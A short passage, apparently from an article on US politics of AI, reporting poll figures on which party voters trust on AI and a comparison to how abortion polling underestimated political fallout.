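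Disapproval alone doesn't threaten a politician if voters don't think the other side would do better. Labow reported that in the same poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Jain thinks this could change very quickly if AI causes visible harm, and he compares it to abortion. Polls had long shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but they gave little idea of how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, worried that only a crisis would make voters treat AI as a priority. Waiting for a crisis would be too late to prevent extinction, unless a smaller disaster came first.
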